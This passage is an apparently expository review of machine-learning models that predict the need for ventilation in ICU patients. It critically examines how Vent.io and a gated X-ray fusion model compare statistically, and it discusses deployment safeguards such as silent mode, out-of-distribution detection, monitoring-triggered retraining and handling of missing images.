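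The comparison with physicians is therefore weak. Lu and Nemati conclude that the gated model was substantially more sensitive, but the physicians identified 3 of 14 positive cases, which is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 8% to 48%. That range includes the results of both gated models. The physicians' median confidence rating was nevertheless 8 out of 10.

The alarm thresholds make the models harder to compare. Lu and Nemati had chosen each threshold on earlier data so that the model would find about 60% of the patients who needed ventilation. On the new patients, Vent.io found 74% and the gated REMEDIS version found 39%. The gated model gave 77 fewer false alarms but missed eight more patients. Raising Vent.io's threshold would also have meant fewer false alarms and more missed patients, and the published figures do not show how the two models would compare at the same sensitivity.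 With only 23 positive cases, chance could account for part of these departures from 60%. The plausible range for the true sensitivity is about 54% to 87% for Vent.io and 22% to 59% for the gated model.

The AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so its rise from 0.752 to 0.860 is better evidence than the counts that the X-ray helped. But it may not describe the same predictions as the counts. If Vent.io's ROC curve has the usual shape, rising steeply and then flattening, a curve through its 74% sensitivity and 63% false-alarm rate has an area of at most 0.65, well below the published 0.752. The AUROC may compare single hours while the counts refer to whole stays, as in the earlier Vent.io study. A long stay includes many hours in which a model can raise a false alarm.

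Results on 4,292 earlier encounters are easier to compare because all the models were trained on the same patients. The AUROC was 0.757 with the record alone, 0.711 with the X-ray alone and 0.833 with the gated model, which combined the two. An attention-based fusion network reached 0.776 with the same two inputs, so the benefit of adding the X-ray depended heavily on how the model combined it with the record.

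The study did not test whether the predictions changed treatment or helped patients. It also did not group the results by the age of the X-ray, which would be straightforward because the software has a timestamp for each image.

### Safeguards while a model is running

Lam, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Development, deployment, and continuous monitoring of a machine learning model*, describe the software around Vent.io in more detail. From January 2024, Vent.io ran in "silent mode" in all ICUs at UC San Diego, calculating live predictions that clinicians did not act on. In the first month, it covered 276 encounters, 16 of them with ventilation, and reached an AUROC of 0.908.

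Vent.io makes no predictions until four hours after admission, and it excludes patients who have no heart rate, blood pressure or laboratory results by then. Values expire after 24 hours, and the software replaces them with the average. The model uses the time since the last measurement to distinguish this average from a real result, whereas MeTra could not identify its preset values.

A further module uses conformal prediction to recognise patients whose data look unlike the training data, which the designers call the model's "conditions for use". It might catch an impossible blood pressure, but it would probably miss a plausible reading from a faulty line. The main results include no direct comparison of the same model with and without the module, so they do not show how much it contributed.

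Lam and colleagues also set rules for monitoring the model. If its monthly AUROC falls below 0.85, they retrain it on data from the previous four months. A new hospital first tests the model on at least five months of its own data and uses it only if the AUROC reaches 0.85, after retraining if necessary. To simulate use at a new hospital, they applied Vent.io to MIMIC-IV, where the AUROC was 0.73. Retraining raised it to 0.873, and a quarter of the available training data was enough to reach an acceptable level.

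Part of the drop at the new hospital may come from differences in the records. In the MIMIC-IV data, 15.4% of patients received ventilation, compared with 5.1% at UC San Diego. Lam and colleagues think the MIMIC-IV rate is higher because that dataset lacks ventilation data from other wards, so they could not exclude patients who were already on a ventilator when they reached the ICU. A monitoring rule can detect a drop in performance, but someone still has to find out whether the patients, the treatment or the data changed.

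Monthly monitoring is also imprecise when few patients need ventilation. If each patient counts once and 16 of 276 need ventilation, a model with a true AUROC of 0.90 would fall below 0.85 by chance in about one month in six. A model with a true AUROC of 0.80 would reach at least 0.85 in almost one month in four. The overall AUROC would also barely change if a faulty X-ray machine affected 5% of patients. Vent.io's AUROC of 0.752 in the later study is well below the limit for retraining, but Lu and Nemati do not mention whether this led to retraining.

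The safeguards differ in how much testing they have had.

| Safeguard | Where it appears | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| Require basic inputs | Vent.io | the whole system in silent mode |
| Limit the age of measurements | Vent.io | the whole system in silent mode |
| Detect unusual data | Vent.io | the whole system in silent mode |
| Retrain after a fall in AUROC | Vent.io | a simulated move to MIMIC-IV |
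| Predict without a missing X-ray | MedFuse and other fusion models | stored records only |
| Refer uncertain cases | Jabbour and colleagues | an online experiment with 259 clinicians |
| Request new tests after a disagreement | Zheng, Chi and Guo | a recommendation only |

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, recommend that a multimodal system show a benefit over the best single-modality test, cope with missing data, and be monitored after deployment. Lu and Nemati tested for such a benefit in new patients, but they excluded everyone without an X-ray and so did not test whether the system could cope with missing data.

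The simplest safeguard for those excluded patients would be to fall back on Vent.io, which needs no image, but the fallback should account for why the image is unavailable. In the example of 1,000 patients with similar records, the risk of a lung problem is 7% if no doctor ordered an X-ray. It is 40% if a doctor ordered one and the software rejected the image as blurred, because the doctor's reason for ordering it still applies. A model that uses only the record gives both patients 20%, which is too high for the first and far too low for the second. The software could distinguish the two cases by checking the list of orders as well as the image archive, then apply a separate correction to each group, as the rectifier of Liang and colleagues does for patterns of missing inputs.
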